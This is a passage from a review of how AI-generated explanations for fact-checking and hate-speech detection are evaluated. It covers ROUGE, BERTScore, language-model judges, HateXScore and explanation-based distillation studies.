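Early models did not explain fact-checks very well. *Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News* (Kazemi, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a program that extracts the sentences most relevant to the claim being checked. One claim was that nearly half of Oregon's children are poor. By the federal definition, about a quarter are poor and roughly another quarter are low-income. The extracted sentences included the correct figure, but GPT-2 wrote that the share was "actually closer to half".

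In all these studies, a fact-checker had already done the research and reached the verdict. The model only had to condense the fact-checker's reasons, so a good score does not mean it could find evidence or explain its own decision.

### How ROUGE and BERTScore work

ROUGE is a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for grading summaries. ROUGE-1 compares single words:

- Precision = shared words / words in the model's text
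- Recall = shared words / words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 also equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. In the invented Tarnwick library example, the reference is the nine-word sentence "The library closed for repairs and reopened in September."

| Model's text | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
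|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The library closed for repairs and never reopened." | 7 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.82 |
| "It reopened in September after roof work." | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.38 |

The false text scores more than twice as high as the true one. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, with or without gaps. Neither would change the ranking here.

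BERTScore can recognise synonyms. A language model called BERT converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. For each of the *n* words in the reference, a program then finds the most similar word in the model's text:

recall = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ are the vectors of a reference word and a word in the model's text, and cos measures how similar they are. Precision works the same way in the other direction. "Work" now counts as a partial match for "repairs". According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), BERTScore agrees with human judgements better than ROUGE, particularly on paraphrases. But nearly every word of the false text still has a close counterpart in the reference. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a text that scores highly on either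 measure can still contain outright hallucinations.

### 960 ways to summarise an article

Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023) thoroughly tested the summarisation approach in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*. They built two datasets in which each entry has a claim, an article and an explanation, which they call a verdict.

| | LIAR++ | FullFact |
|---|---|---|
| Source | PolitiFact, 2007–2016 | Full Fact, a British site, 2010–2021 |
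| Entries | 6,451 | 1,838 |
| Average article | 818 words | 632 words |
| Average explanation | 114 words | 30 words |

LIAR++ is a revision of LIAR-PLUS, the dataset that Atanasova and colleagues used. Russo and colleagues dropped entries whose "explanation" was just the last five sentences of the article. They also kept sentences such as "this statement is false", which LIAR-PLUS omits so that the explanation doesn't reveal the label to a model. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, because a stock phrase at the end of every LIAR++ reference is easy to match.

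The models accepted at most 512 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and 98% of the LIAR++ articles exceeded the lower limit. Russo and colleagues shortened the articles in ten ways and gave the shortened versions to four models. They tried each model without training, after training on the articles, and after training on the articles together with the claims. They also tried four methods of choosing the next word and used two datasets, which gave 2 × 10 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 960 configurations. The table shows the main ROUGE-L results.

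| Method | LIAR++ | FullFact |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the article's opening sentences | 0.196 | 0.182 |
| Copy the most central sentences | 0.194 | 0.180 |
| Copy the sentences most similar to the claim | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Best model trained on the same site | 0.371 | 0.269 |
| Best model trained on the other site | 0.184 | 0.200 |
| One model trained on both sites | 0.370 | 0.272 |

Using the claim to select sentences worked best on both datasets, LIAR++ and FullFact. Giving the claim to the model as well raised ROUGE-1 for all four models, by about 0.01 on LIAR++ and 0.03 on FullFact. Russo and colleagues also recommend keeping the selected sentences in their original order, but that order scored higher on ROUGE-1 in only five of eight comparisons.

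A sentence that resembles the claim may just repeat it. One claim was that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in the UK. Full Fact explained that these were events reported after vaccination, "not necessarily because of it". The two sentences that the program selected repeat the claim and add that there had been just over 1,470 deaths following vaccination. A reader could easily take this as confirmation. The best pipeline, which rewrote the selected sentences, produced a text explaining that a death after vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it. But the text also called the claim "technically correct", and it used so few of Full Fact's words that its ROUGE-1 is only 0.23.

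The four models were versions of T5, Pegasus and BART built for summarising. They had 305 to 738 million parameters and were much smaller than the chatbots other researchers were prompting in 2023. The results therefore can't show how well ChatGPT would have done. No one rated the explanations either. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs carefully designed human evaluations.

### Scoring well without explaining

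Russo and colleagues point out that a program could get a high ROUGE score by writing "It is not true that" and then repeating the claim. They did not test this, but one of Kotonya and Toni's examples shows how well it can work. The claim is that under Obamacare, patients aged 76 and over must have their primary care physicians admit them to hospital, or Medicare won't cover them. The journalist's explanation denies this in almost the same words and gives no reason. The claim with "It is not true that" in front has 29 words, the journalist's explanation has 27, and they share 25, so ROUGE-1 is 50/56 = 0.89. One of Kotonya and Toni's models wrote an explanation with the useful information that no provision sets an upper age limit on Medicare coverage, but it scores only about 0.39.

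The trick would work better on LIAR++ than on FullFact. PolitiFact's explanations tend to open by quoting the claim, and on average they contain 65% of its words in the original order, compared with 26% for Full Fact's explanations.

House style also affects the score. Russo and colleagues trained a model on PolitiFact's articles and gave it a Full Fact article about the claim that university applications had fallen by 4%. Full Fact's explanation is a single sentence confirming the drop. The model also confirmed it, attributed it to falls in England, Wales and the EU, mentioned the smaller number of 18-year-olds, and ended in PolitiFact's manner with "We rate this claim True." Its 67 words included 14 of the 20 in Full Fact's explanation, giving a recall of 0.70, a precision of 0.21 and an F1 of 0.32. Many readers would probably prefer the longer version if the added details are right.

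On the other site's articles, the models scored lower than a method that copied the sentences most similar to the claim. Russo and colleagues attribute this to the difference in style, not to worse explanations. Examples like the one about university applications support their view, but without human ratings it is unclear whether quality fell too. If they are right, roughly half of the ROUGE-L score on LIAR++ depends on matching PolitiFact's style.

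The most serious failure, giving the wrong verdict, barely affects the score. The models occasionally wrote "we rate this statement as false" about true claims, because the sentence is so common in LIAR++. If a 114-word explanation matches its reference except that "true" has become "false", ROUGE-1 falls by 1/114, or 0.009. That is less than the gap between the two best models on LIAR++, which was 0.016.

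### How the scores compare with human judgements

Atanasova and colleagues compared two versions of their model. One learned only to pick sentences similar to PolitiFact's, and the other also learned to predict the label. The first had a slightly higher ROUGE-L score (31.6 against 30.9, out of 100), but when three annotators ranked explanations of 40 claims, their combined rankings favoured the second, both overall and for covering the important points. This evidence is weak, because the annotators agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for the overall ranking) and one of them preferred the first version.

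In one of their examples, PolitiFact rated as half-true a claim that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The reference explanation mostly repeats what the politician said, and so does the explanation with the higher ROUGE scores. The other explanation cites a chart showing 699,924 cancelled modifications, slightly more than half, and scores lower because the reference omits this relevant fact.

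The annotators did rank PolitiFact's own explanations first overall, so in 2020 a model could usually improve by becoming more like the reference. This was no longer safe to assume four years later, when Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024) returned to the FullFact data with Llama 2 and other instruction-following models in *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking*. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 made its explanations more similar to the references. But when three evaluators compared explanations of 72 claims in pairs, they largely judged the versions without fine-tuning more informative than both the fine-tuned model's explanations and the references.

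Russo and colleagues suggest that Full Fact's short explanations did badly because the site prints them beside the full article, so they don't have to make sense on their own. Length may also have mattered, since the fine-tuned model answered a claim about face masks in one 12-word sentence, which leaves little room for evidence. The evaluators were language-technology specialists, and ordinary readers might choose differently. Even so, if the reference is worse than the model's explanation, a score for similarity to the reference can't show that the model's is better.

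The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. Kazemi and colleagues also tested their two methods on reviews of health journalism. GPT-2's texts had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the extracted ones (20.0 to 19.4) when the reference was the reviewers' explanations, but a lower one (15.7 to 23.5) when the reference was the relevant sentences in the news articles. This is partly expected, because a program that copies sentences from an article has an advantage when the reference consists of sentences from the same article.

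### What the scores are still good for

A program can calculate ROUGE for thousands of explanations with little effort, and repeating the calculation on the same texts with the same settings gives the same result. Human ratings of just 20 explanations from each of Russo and colleagues' 960 configurations would have required 19,200 judgements, even with one rater per explanation. Similarity is a reasonable first test for questions such as which sentences to feed into a model, because the systems have the same training data and learn the same house style, which affect all the scores about equally. Using the claim to select sentences also gave an advantage on both datasets, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to one site's style.

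Similarity scores are much less suitable for comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted chatbot. Only the fine-tuned model has learned to quote the claim and end with "We rate this claim False", and both habits would raise its score. Similarly, Hasanain and colleagues' propaganda models had a higher BERTScore after training, which showed that they wrote more like o1.

ROUGE scores also mean little on their own, because any two English texts share common words. *RECOM* (2026) compared five models' answers to Reddit questions with human answers. By the more generous of its two methods, the average ROUGE-1 was between 0.22 and 0.25 with the real references and between 0.13 and 0.17 with random ones. The answers therefore kept more than half of their score even when the reference was unrelated to the question. A paper that reports a ROUGE-1 of 0.25 should also report the score of an unrelated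 or trivial text.

### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Fact-checking benchmarks have begun to replace these scores. The 2025 version of AVerImaTeC, a dataset of claims that combine images and text, used ROUGE-1 to grade explanations. Cao, Deng and colleagues dropped ROUGE-1 for a competition on the same data because they considered it too inflexible for free-form writing (*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, 2026). They instead had a language model compare each explanation with the reference, which is still a human-written text.

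EuroVerdict, a newer dataset from Russo's group, contains 1,642 claims with explanations in eight European languages. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) used it to grade only labels, so researchers don't always test explanations even when a dataset includes reference explanations. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* combined automatic scores with a language-model judge and expert ratings. The experts found the generated articles less useful in practice than articles written by professionals.

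ROUGE remains common in related tasks. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a competition on answering scientific questions in which ROUGE and BERTScore are the main measures. *MEDIAREF* (2026), which covers background checks on news sources, reports ROUGE-L and two measures based on individual facts. For these two, a model splits the reference into facts, then checks whether the generated text agrees with or contradicts each one. This method should catch the false claim in the Tarnwick example that the library never reopened, which ROUGE-1 scored at 0.82.

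Some researchers evaluate explanations without comparing them to a human-written text. In *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*, Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024) worked with social media rumours for which nobody had written explanations. They gave ChatGPT each rumour with a generated explanation and asked whether the explanation showed the rumour to be true, false or unverified. Atanasova and colleagues had earlier asked people to guess labels in a similar way. This kind of test measures whether an explanation points to a label, so an explanation that only adds "It is not true that" to the claim could pass unless the grader also requires evidence.

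In 2026, CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking, added a task in which systems write a whole fact-checking article from the claim, the verdict and the evidence. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) say they wanted to measure usefulness to professionals rather than similarity to expert writing. They also wanted to prevent cheating, since part of the test data was already public. The main score combines the accuracy of the citations, the share of the supplied evidence that the article cites, and whether the statements in the system's article follow from the expert's article and vice versa (entailment).

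Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, report that the entailment measure also gives higher scores to passages written like the reference, regardless of their facts. Their system filled a fixed template by copying one sentence from each source and putting "According to" and the website's name in front. It came second of 11 teams. When they had the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 write the articles instead, the overall score fell by 0.070 in a test on 50 claims, partly because the model made mistakes in the required citation format. The winning team scored 0.671 on citation accuracy, which does not depend on the expert's article, compared with 0.299 for the template.

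## Whether language models can grade explanations

Because similarity to a reference text is a poor guide to quality, many researchers ask a language model to grade explanations. This costs far less than hiring human raters and can be done without a reference text. In the studies so far, language models have come fairly close to trained people in rating how clear or informative an explanation is, but they have often misjudged whether it is true. The human ratings they are compared with also vary a great deal in quality.

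### How far people agree with each other

*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up to the 2023 study of ChatGPT and hateful tweets and shares three of its authors. It used 100 human-written explanations each from LIAR-PLUS, ElSherief and colleagues' Latent Hatred dataset, and e-SNLI, in which people explain why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. Raters scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity.

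The first raters were experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, whose agreement was only 0.139 on Krippendorff's alpha. Huang and colleagues replaced them with seven graduate students, who received training and had to answer nine of ten test questions correctly. Three students rated each explanation, and their agreement was 0.721. The formula is:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between raters, usually the average squared difference between their scores. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the explanations at random. Disagreement was therefore 86% of the level expected by chance among the crowdworkers and 28% among the students.

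Alpha also depends on how much the explanations differ in quality. Suppose two raters score three good explanations (6, 7), (6, 6) and (7, 6), and a bad one (2, 2). Alpha is 0.94 for all four explanations but −0.25 without the bad one, even though the other scores are the same. Differences in quality can't explain the gap between the crowdworkers and the students, because both groups worked on the same data.

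The 2023 study recruited its raters in a similar way, so the crowdworkers' low agreement casts some doubt on the tie it found for informativeness. Raters this inconsistent could easily miss a real difference.

Crowdworkers can do better with a concrete task and a strict test, as the four who marked errors for Kim and colleagues did. The students' training taught them all one standard from the same examples, so their agreement shows that they applied it consistently, but not that it was right.

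The students' ratings cost $450 and took 30 hours. ChatGPT's, from the May 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, cost $2 and took two hours. ChatGPT rated every explanation three times, and the agreement between its ratings (alpha of 0.743) was about the same as the agreement between students.

### Two, three or seven grades

ChatGPT's average ratings correlated well with the students' (Pearson coefficients from 0.64 to 0.89). Huang and colleagues then tested whether it could pick the right grade on scales of two grades (low and high), three (low, moderate and high) and seven. The table gives its average F1 across the grades, weighted by how common each grade is. The number in brackets is the F1 of a baseline that always picks the most common grade.

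| Explanations | Two grades | Three grades | Seven grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, informativeness | 0.88 (0.60) | 0.64 (0.30) | 0.36 (0.10) |
| e-SNLI, clarity | 0.85 (0.67) | 0.77 (0.43) | 0.51 (0.16) |
| LIAR-PLUS, informativeness | 0.97 (0.88) | 0.84 (0.77) | 0.53 (0.32) |
| LIAR-PLUS, clarity | 1.00 (0.91) | 0.90 (0.84) | 0.58 (0.50) |
| Latent Hatred, informativeness | 0.97 (0.96) | 0.87 (0.74) | 0.58 (0.28) |
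| Latent Hatred, clarity | 0.95 (0.96) | 0.81 (0.71) | 0.46 (0.23) |

On two grades, ChatGPT's 0.97 and 0.95 for Latent Hatred look excellent, but the baseline scored 0.96 without reading anything. The reason is that the students gave nearly all of these explanations a 4 or more, which counts as high. If a share *p* of the explanations are high, the baseline's F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for that grade and zero for the low grade, so its weighted average is:

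2*p*² / (1 + *p*)

For this to equal 0.96, *p* has to be about 0.97, so only about three of the 100 explanations were low. That is far too few to show whether ChatGPT can recognise a bad one. ChatGPT's published error rates imply about four mistakes on informativeness and six on clarity, compared with about three for the baseline.

The other datasets are a better test. By the same calculation, about six LIAR-PLUS explanations were unclear, and ChatGPT identified all of them. For informativeness in e-SNLI, it made about 13 mistakes, compared with 28 for the baseline.

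Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT agrees better with people on coarser scales. Its F1 is higher there, but so is the baseline's. ChatGPT's average lead over the baseline was 0.11 with two grades, 0.17 with three and 0.24 with seven, although the coarser scales left less room for a lead. On the seven-grade scale for Latent Hatred, ChatGPT chose the exact grade more often than the baseline did, but its typical error was slightly larger (0.86 against 0.80 for informativeness).

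The prompt for LIAR-PLUS includes an example of a good explanation that is about Medicare funding under the Affordable Care Act, although the claim is about an income tax cut. The prompt gives this explanation 6 out of 7 for informativeness. ChatGPT's ratings still matched the students' fairly well, so perhaps the example had little influence.

### Comparing explanations in pairs

People often find it easier to choose between two explanations than to score one. Huang and colleagues therefore asked the students and ChatGPT which explanation in a pair was more informative or clearer, allowing ties, and used the earlier ratings as the correct answers. On average, the students' F1 score was 4.6 percentage points higher than ChatGPT's for informativeness but 3.1 points lower for clarity.

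The students and ChatGPT both did poorly at comparing Latent Hatred explanations that were one grade apart in informativeness, with F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.15. With a gap of four grades, the scores rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The students couldn't reliably reproduce a one-grade difference in their own group's ratings, so missing one shouldn't count much against a model.

The results for e-SNLI are harder to understand. Even with a gap of six grades, the widest possible, the students scored 0.50 for informativeness and ChatGPT 0.54. The wording may partly explain this, because the question in the published prompt for these logic problems is which explanation better shows why "this tweet" would seem hateful. That phrase was apparently left over from the hate speech prompt, and the students received the same information.

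Adding the most similar rated example to the prompt helped ChatGPT compare pairs of LIAR-PLUS explanations, but it increased ChatGPT's typical error on the seven-grade scale for all three datasets.

### Clarity and faithfulness are different tests

GPT-4 Turbo was a stronger model than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its faithfulness scores barely correlated with the errors that Kim and colleagues' crowdworkers found. The main reason for the contrast is probably that the two models were asked different questions. A judge can assess clarity by reading the explanation alone, but to assess faithfulness it has to compare every statement with the evidence.

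In Huang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT could not have checked the LIAR-PLUS explanations against PolitiFact's articles, because it received only the claim, the label, the speaker, the setting and the explanation. Without the article, the invented explanation that Tarnwick library closed for repairs "costing £2 million" would probably get full marks for clarity. It might also gain points for informativeness, because the false figure looks like a useful detail.

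The explanations also differed. Some in e-SNLI are barely sentences, so a judge can easily tell them from good ones. One is only the claim that something "doesn't mean" it is a science class. Kim and colleagues used fluent text from a single model, and its faults were mostly small.

The low correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's and the crowdworkers' judgements may be partly due to their different criteria. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to penalise explanations that omit crucial details, but the crowdworkers' list of nine errors has no category for omissions. The list does include irrelevant evidence, which the basic instructions to GPT-4 Turbo don't mention. This mismatch may partly explain why adding the list to the instructions helped a little.

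### HateXScore

Researchers can also have a program check specific features of an explanation. Hu and Lee designed HateXScore to do this for hate speech. It is the average of four components:

- **Conclusion.** This is 1 if the explanation states that the text is hateful or non-hateful, and 0 otherwise. The program looks for set phrases.
- **Quotation.** The program hides the words that the explanation quotes from the post and measures how far the model's probability of "hateful" changes, from *p* to *p*′. The score is |*p* − *p*′| if the model's label was "hateful" and 1 − |*p* − *p*′| if it was "non-hateful". It is 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or the whole post.
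- **Target.** This is 1 if the explanation names a protected group from a list, by default the United Nations' list. For hateful posts, the explanation must also connect the group to the hateful content.
- **Consistency.** For a "hateful" label, this is 1 if the quotation score is at least 0.3 and the target score is 1. For a "non-hateful" label, it is 1 if the quotation score is below 0.3 and the target score is 0.

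Take the invented post "Funny how the pickpockets turned up the same week as the refugee bus." A model labels it hateful and explains: "The post is hateful because 'the pickpockets turned up' implies that refugees are thieves." Suppose the probability of "hateful" is 0.92 with the full post and 0.35 with the quoted words hidden. The quotation score is 0.57, and if refugees are on the list, the total is:

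(1 + 0.57 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.89

If the explanation said "newcomers" and the list did not contain that word, the target score would drop to 0, and consistency would drop with it. The total would fall by half a point, to 0.39, because the formula in effect counts the target twice.

The quotation component is valuable because it tests process faithfulness, at least in part. It works like the tampering in the Tarnwick example.

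The rule for non-hateful labels is harder to defend. A quotation score near 1 is supposed to be good because it means the quoted words didn't affect the label, but the consistency rule requires a score below 0.3. A sensible explanation of a harmless post that mentions no group could therefore get 1, 1, 0 and 0, for an overall score of 0.5.

This rule can't have produced all of Hu and Lee's results. Half of the 4,000 texts in KOLD, a Korean dataset, are hateful, and GPT-4o labelled 74.1% of the texts correctly, so it can't have labelled more than about 76% of them hateful. It named a protected group in 99.7% of its explanations, so under this rule almost every "non-hateful" label should have a consistency of 0, and the average could not exceed about 0.76. The published average is 0.980, so either the software follows a different rule or the figure is wrong.

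### What HateXScore found

Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets. The table shows the average HateXScore for four of the models, with the share of correct labels in brackets.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Qwen-7B | LLaMA-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (explicit) | 0.88 (77%) | 0.82 (70%) | 0.83 (64%) | 0.58 (67%) |
| HateCheck (explicit) | 0.90 (92%) | 0.80 (83%) | 0.85 (93%) | 0.55 (85%) |
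| Latent Hatred (implicit) | 0.83 (72%) | 0.80 (59%) | 0.78 (65%) | 0.57 (40%) |
| HASOC (implicit) | 0.83 (56%) | 0.75 (62%) | 0.71 (59%) | 0.53 (57%) |
| ToxiCN (Chinese) | 0.91 (69%) | 0.81 (68%) | 0.48 (66%) | 0.55 (65%) |
| KOLD (Korean) | 0.94 (74%) | 0.82 (62%) | 0.56 (53%) | 0.41 (55%) |

Scores were mostly lower for implicit than for explicit hate speech. GPT-4o named a protected group in only 53% of its explanations in HASOC, compared with 98% in HateXplain. LLaMA-8B scored low in Chinese and Korean partly because the program found a stated conclusion, one component of the score, in only about half of its explanations. The reasoning in the rest may have been bad, or the model may just have ignored the required format.

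The score can differ widely from the accuracy of the labels. Mistral-7B labelled 85% of HateCheck correctly, but hiding the words it quoted had little effect, and its average quotation score was 0.16. On HASOC, GPT-4o's labels were barely better than chance, yet its explanations scored 0.83.

A perfect score doesn't mean that the label is right. One post reads, "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." The dataset labels it non-hateful, and many readers would take it as an attack on the Ku Klux Klan, but an explanation that calls it hateful because of the slur scores 1.0. When Hu and Lee replaced the quoted slur with "white bubble", the score fell to 0.5, so the program does detect a false quotation. They recommend using HateXScore alongside accuracy, which seems right.

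They also report that the pattern of results holds when the prompt includes two worked examples. This is true for GPT-4o, but LLaMA-8B's score on HateXplain fell from 0.83 to 0.48, moving it from second place to last.

Hu and Lee checked the program against the three annotators who reviewed 600 of GPT-4o's explanations in English and Chinese. The annotators decided whether each explanation quoted words that influenced the label and whether it named the right group. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.758 for quotations and 0.731 for groups. With the program as a fourth rater, it was 0.783 and 0.746, so the program agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

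This is a good result for the target component. The quotation result is harder to interpret, because the annotators could only judge whether the quoted words looked like a good reason. The agreement suggests that, for GPT-4o, such words usually affected the label. This may not be true of weaker models like Mistral-7B, whose explanations the annotators didn't see.

### Quality claims without human raters

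Some studies use a model's grades as their only measure of explanation quality. *LLM-GAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo write fake news and another try to detect it, with each revising its strategies after a failure. GPT-4o then scored the detector's explanations from 1 to 7 on nine criteria, with no human annotators involved. These explanations scored higher than those of ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo on all nine, for example 6.1 against 4.7 on accuracy and 5.2 against 3.8 on fact-checking.

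The improved detector also gave more correct labels (81% against 73% on the Chinese dataset), so its explanations may have scored higher only because they more often supported the right answer. Wang and colleagues don't mention giving GPT-4o any evidence, and without it GPT-4o would have had to rely on memory to recognise an invented source. The detector used such a source in one of their examples, a news item about a technology forum in Shanghai in which someone had altered a person's name. It called the item real and cited unnamed "reports" that the person with the false name had given a speech there.

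*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) still used GPT-3.5 to grade explanations, though it added a check by five people on 30 claims. GPT-3.5 gave the best scores on nearly every measure to a version of the system that was given the true labels. The paper treats this version as an upper bound on quality, even though its explanations were conditioned on those labels.

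### Judges in 2026

GPT-5.2 agreed with people more than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024, though the tasks differ. *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores with human ratings of how helpful 300 fact-checking notes were, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.376. Ignoring ties, this means GPT-5.2 and the raters agreed on which of two notes was more helpful about 69% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4 Turbo's best result on faithfulness. GPT-5.2 had a human-written note for comparison but no web search, so it couldn't check the sources. Singh and colleagues sensibly use human ratings as their main measure.

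In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a model graded replies to health misinformation. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average rating of three doctoral students, and its overall quality score matched theirs 73% of the time after rounding.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* took claims and labels from EuroVerdict and had two models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, grade new explanations by smaller models. When key details in most of the relevant evidence were altered, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 17%, but DeepSeek R1's average grade for Llama's explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. The paper suggests that automated grading underestimates the damage. The grades may still be reasonable, because DeepSeek R1 was also given the altered evidence, and an explanation that follows false evidence to a wrong verdict is still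 faithful to that evidence. In addition, 15 of the 25 points are for avoiding political, sociocultural and linguistic bias, which the altered evidence would hardly affect.

The study's author graded explanations for 60 claims before seeing the models' grades. The rank correlation with the author's grades was high for both DeepSeek R1 (0.82) and GPT-4.1 (0.88). But the sample mixes four languages, and the Romanian explanations were much worse than the English ones, so a model could achieve a high correlation partly by detecting this difference. With altered evidence, the author gave the German explanations a higher average grade than the English ones (15.1 against 13.3), while both models ranked English first.

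The two judges' correlation with each other was higher still, at 0.93. Agreement between models may only reflect shared faults, as Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) found with 12 open-weight models in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. The models graded human-written replies to hateful posts, and their grades were compared with the scores of five experts. When judging which of two replies was more coherent, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other but no more than 0.21 with the experts.

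Qwen 2.5 72B agreed most with the experts on single replies, but its agreement was only 0.19. Skewed ratings probably lowered this figure, since the experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence. Alali and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 72B agreed more with the experts on pairs of replies when it scored each reply separately and a program compared the scores (0.35) than when it compared the replies directly (0.25).

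Close agreement with human raters doesn't show that a model grades explanations correctly, because people and models can make the same mistakes. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), both gave longer explanations higher ratings, with correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether a model's justification helps a rater tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Human and model raters agreed closely, but existing models' justifications did little to help either. Such a judge can predict what readers will believe, so it is useful for measuring plausibility but not for finding errors.

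The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges graded explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one only 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when one judge, Luna, was asked a specific question about the outcome, it ranked explanations whose advice would work above the others 97% of the time. The fact-checking equivalent would be to give the judge the evidence and ask whether each name, number and event in the explanation appears in it.

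## Whether reasoning before the label improves detection

A model that works out what a post implies before deciding whether it is hateful should label more posts correctly, and its explanation should describe a step it actually took. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that reasoning before the label significantly improves the detection of subtle abuse, and that training on explanations teaches a model how to think about toxicity. If good reasoning reliably led to correct labels, researchers could grade explanations more easily by checking the labels.

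Asking a model to reason before giving the label has raised accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others. Training on explanations often makes small models more accurate, but in two well-known studies the models learned to give the label before the explanation, or often to state it in the explanation's opening words.

### Small models that learn from a larger model's reasons

Human notes on hateful posts tend to skip the reasoning. One post in SBIC, a dataset of offensive and harmless posts, asks why so many white people own pets and answers, "Because they can't own people anymore." The annotators recorded the implied message as "black people should be slaves", without explaining how the joke depends on the history of slavery. *HARE* uses a larger model to fill such gaps:

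1. GPT-3.5-Turbo reads a post, decides whether it is offensive and explains why step by step. In the free version it sees only the post. In the human-guided version it also sees the annotators' notes on the target group and the implied message, if there are any.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo reads the post again with its own reasoning and gives a label.
3. If this label matches the gold label, the reasoning goes into the training data. Otherwise only the gold label does.
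4. A smaller model learns to write the label and then the reasoning.

The table shows the percentage of labels that Flan-T5-Large (780 million parameters) got right. The last two columns are for the model trained on SBIC and tested on datasets it had not seen.

| Training | SBIC | Latent Hatred | HateXplain (unseen) | DynaHate (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.7 | 78.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
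| Labels and human notes | 83.5 | 80.1 | 68.8 | 64.7 |
| HARE, free | 85.2 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| HARE, human-guided | 84.9 | 81.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |

Both versions also beat label-only training with the four other models tested, by between 1 and 7 percentage points. The gains on unseen datasets are larger, although some of them come from flagging more posts. If *e* is the share of wrong labels and *F* the F1 score for offensive posts, the share of all posts that the model correctly flags is:

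*Fe* / 2(1 − *F*)

On DynaHate, this share rose from 37% with label-only training (*F* = 0.674) to 48% with the free version (*F* = 0.752). Total errors fell by less than 4 percentage points, so the free version must also have wrongly flagged about 8 more posts in every 100. But on HateXplain, it wrongly flagged about 3 fewer posts in every 100.

In HARE, only GPT-3.5-Turbo reasons before it labels a post. The smaller model's output begins with "The answer is", so the reasons that follow can't have helped it judge that post and can only have helped during training.

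In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) studied how this kind of training helps by training three small models on a larger model's explanations of commonsense questions. In all nine comparisons, accuracy was 0.6 to 9 percentage points higher when the explanation came after the answer than when it came before. They then shuffled the words of each explanation into nonsense. Accuracy fell by at most 3 points when the explanation came after the answer, but GPT-2's accuracy on one dataset fell from 67% to 35% when the explanation came first.

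Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that a few key words linking the question to the answer are enough to produce the benefit. The same could be true of HARE, since its small models also write the label first. Training them on shuffled explanations would be an easy way to test this.

### Explanations written from the gold label

*HateCOT* (Nghiem and Daumé, 2024) drew on more sources than HARE, with 52,137 samples from eight datasets of offensive language, each paired with an explanation. GPT-3.5-Turbo received each post with its gold label, the label definitions and any annotators' notes, then explained step by step why the post should have that label.

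Models trained on HateCOT write the explanation first and the label last. But the training explanations were written with the label already known, and several of the published examples reveal it at the start. One begins, "This post should be labelled as 'Not Hate' because". A model that learns to write this way has in effect chosen its label before giving any reasons.

Nghiem and Daumé tested the models on datasets that were not part of HateCOT. Without further training, Llama 2 labelled posts in HateCheck and HateXplain better when asked to explain first, but it did worse on Latent Hatred, including a version with six types of implicit hate. Reasoning is supposed to be most useful for subtle posts like those in Latent Hatred.

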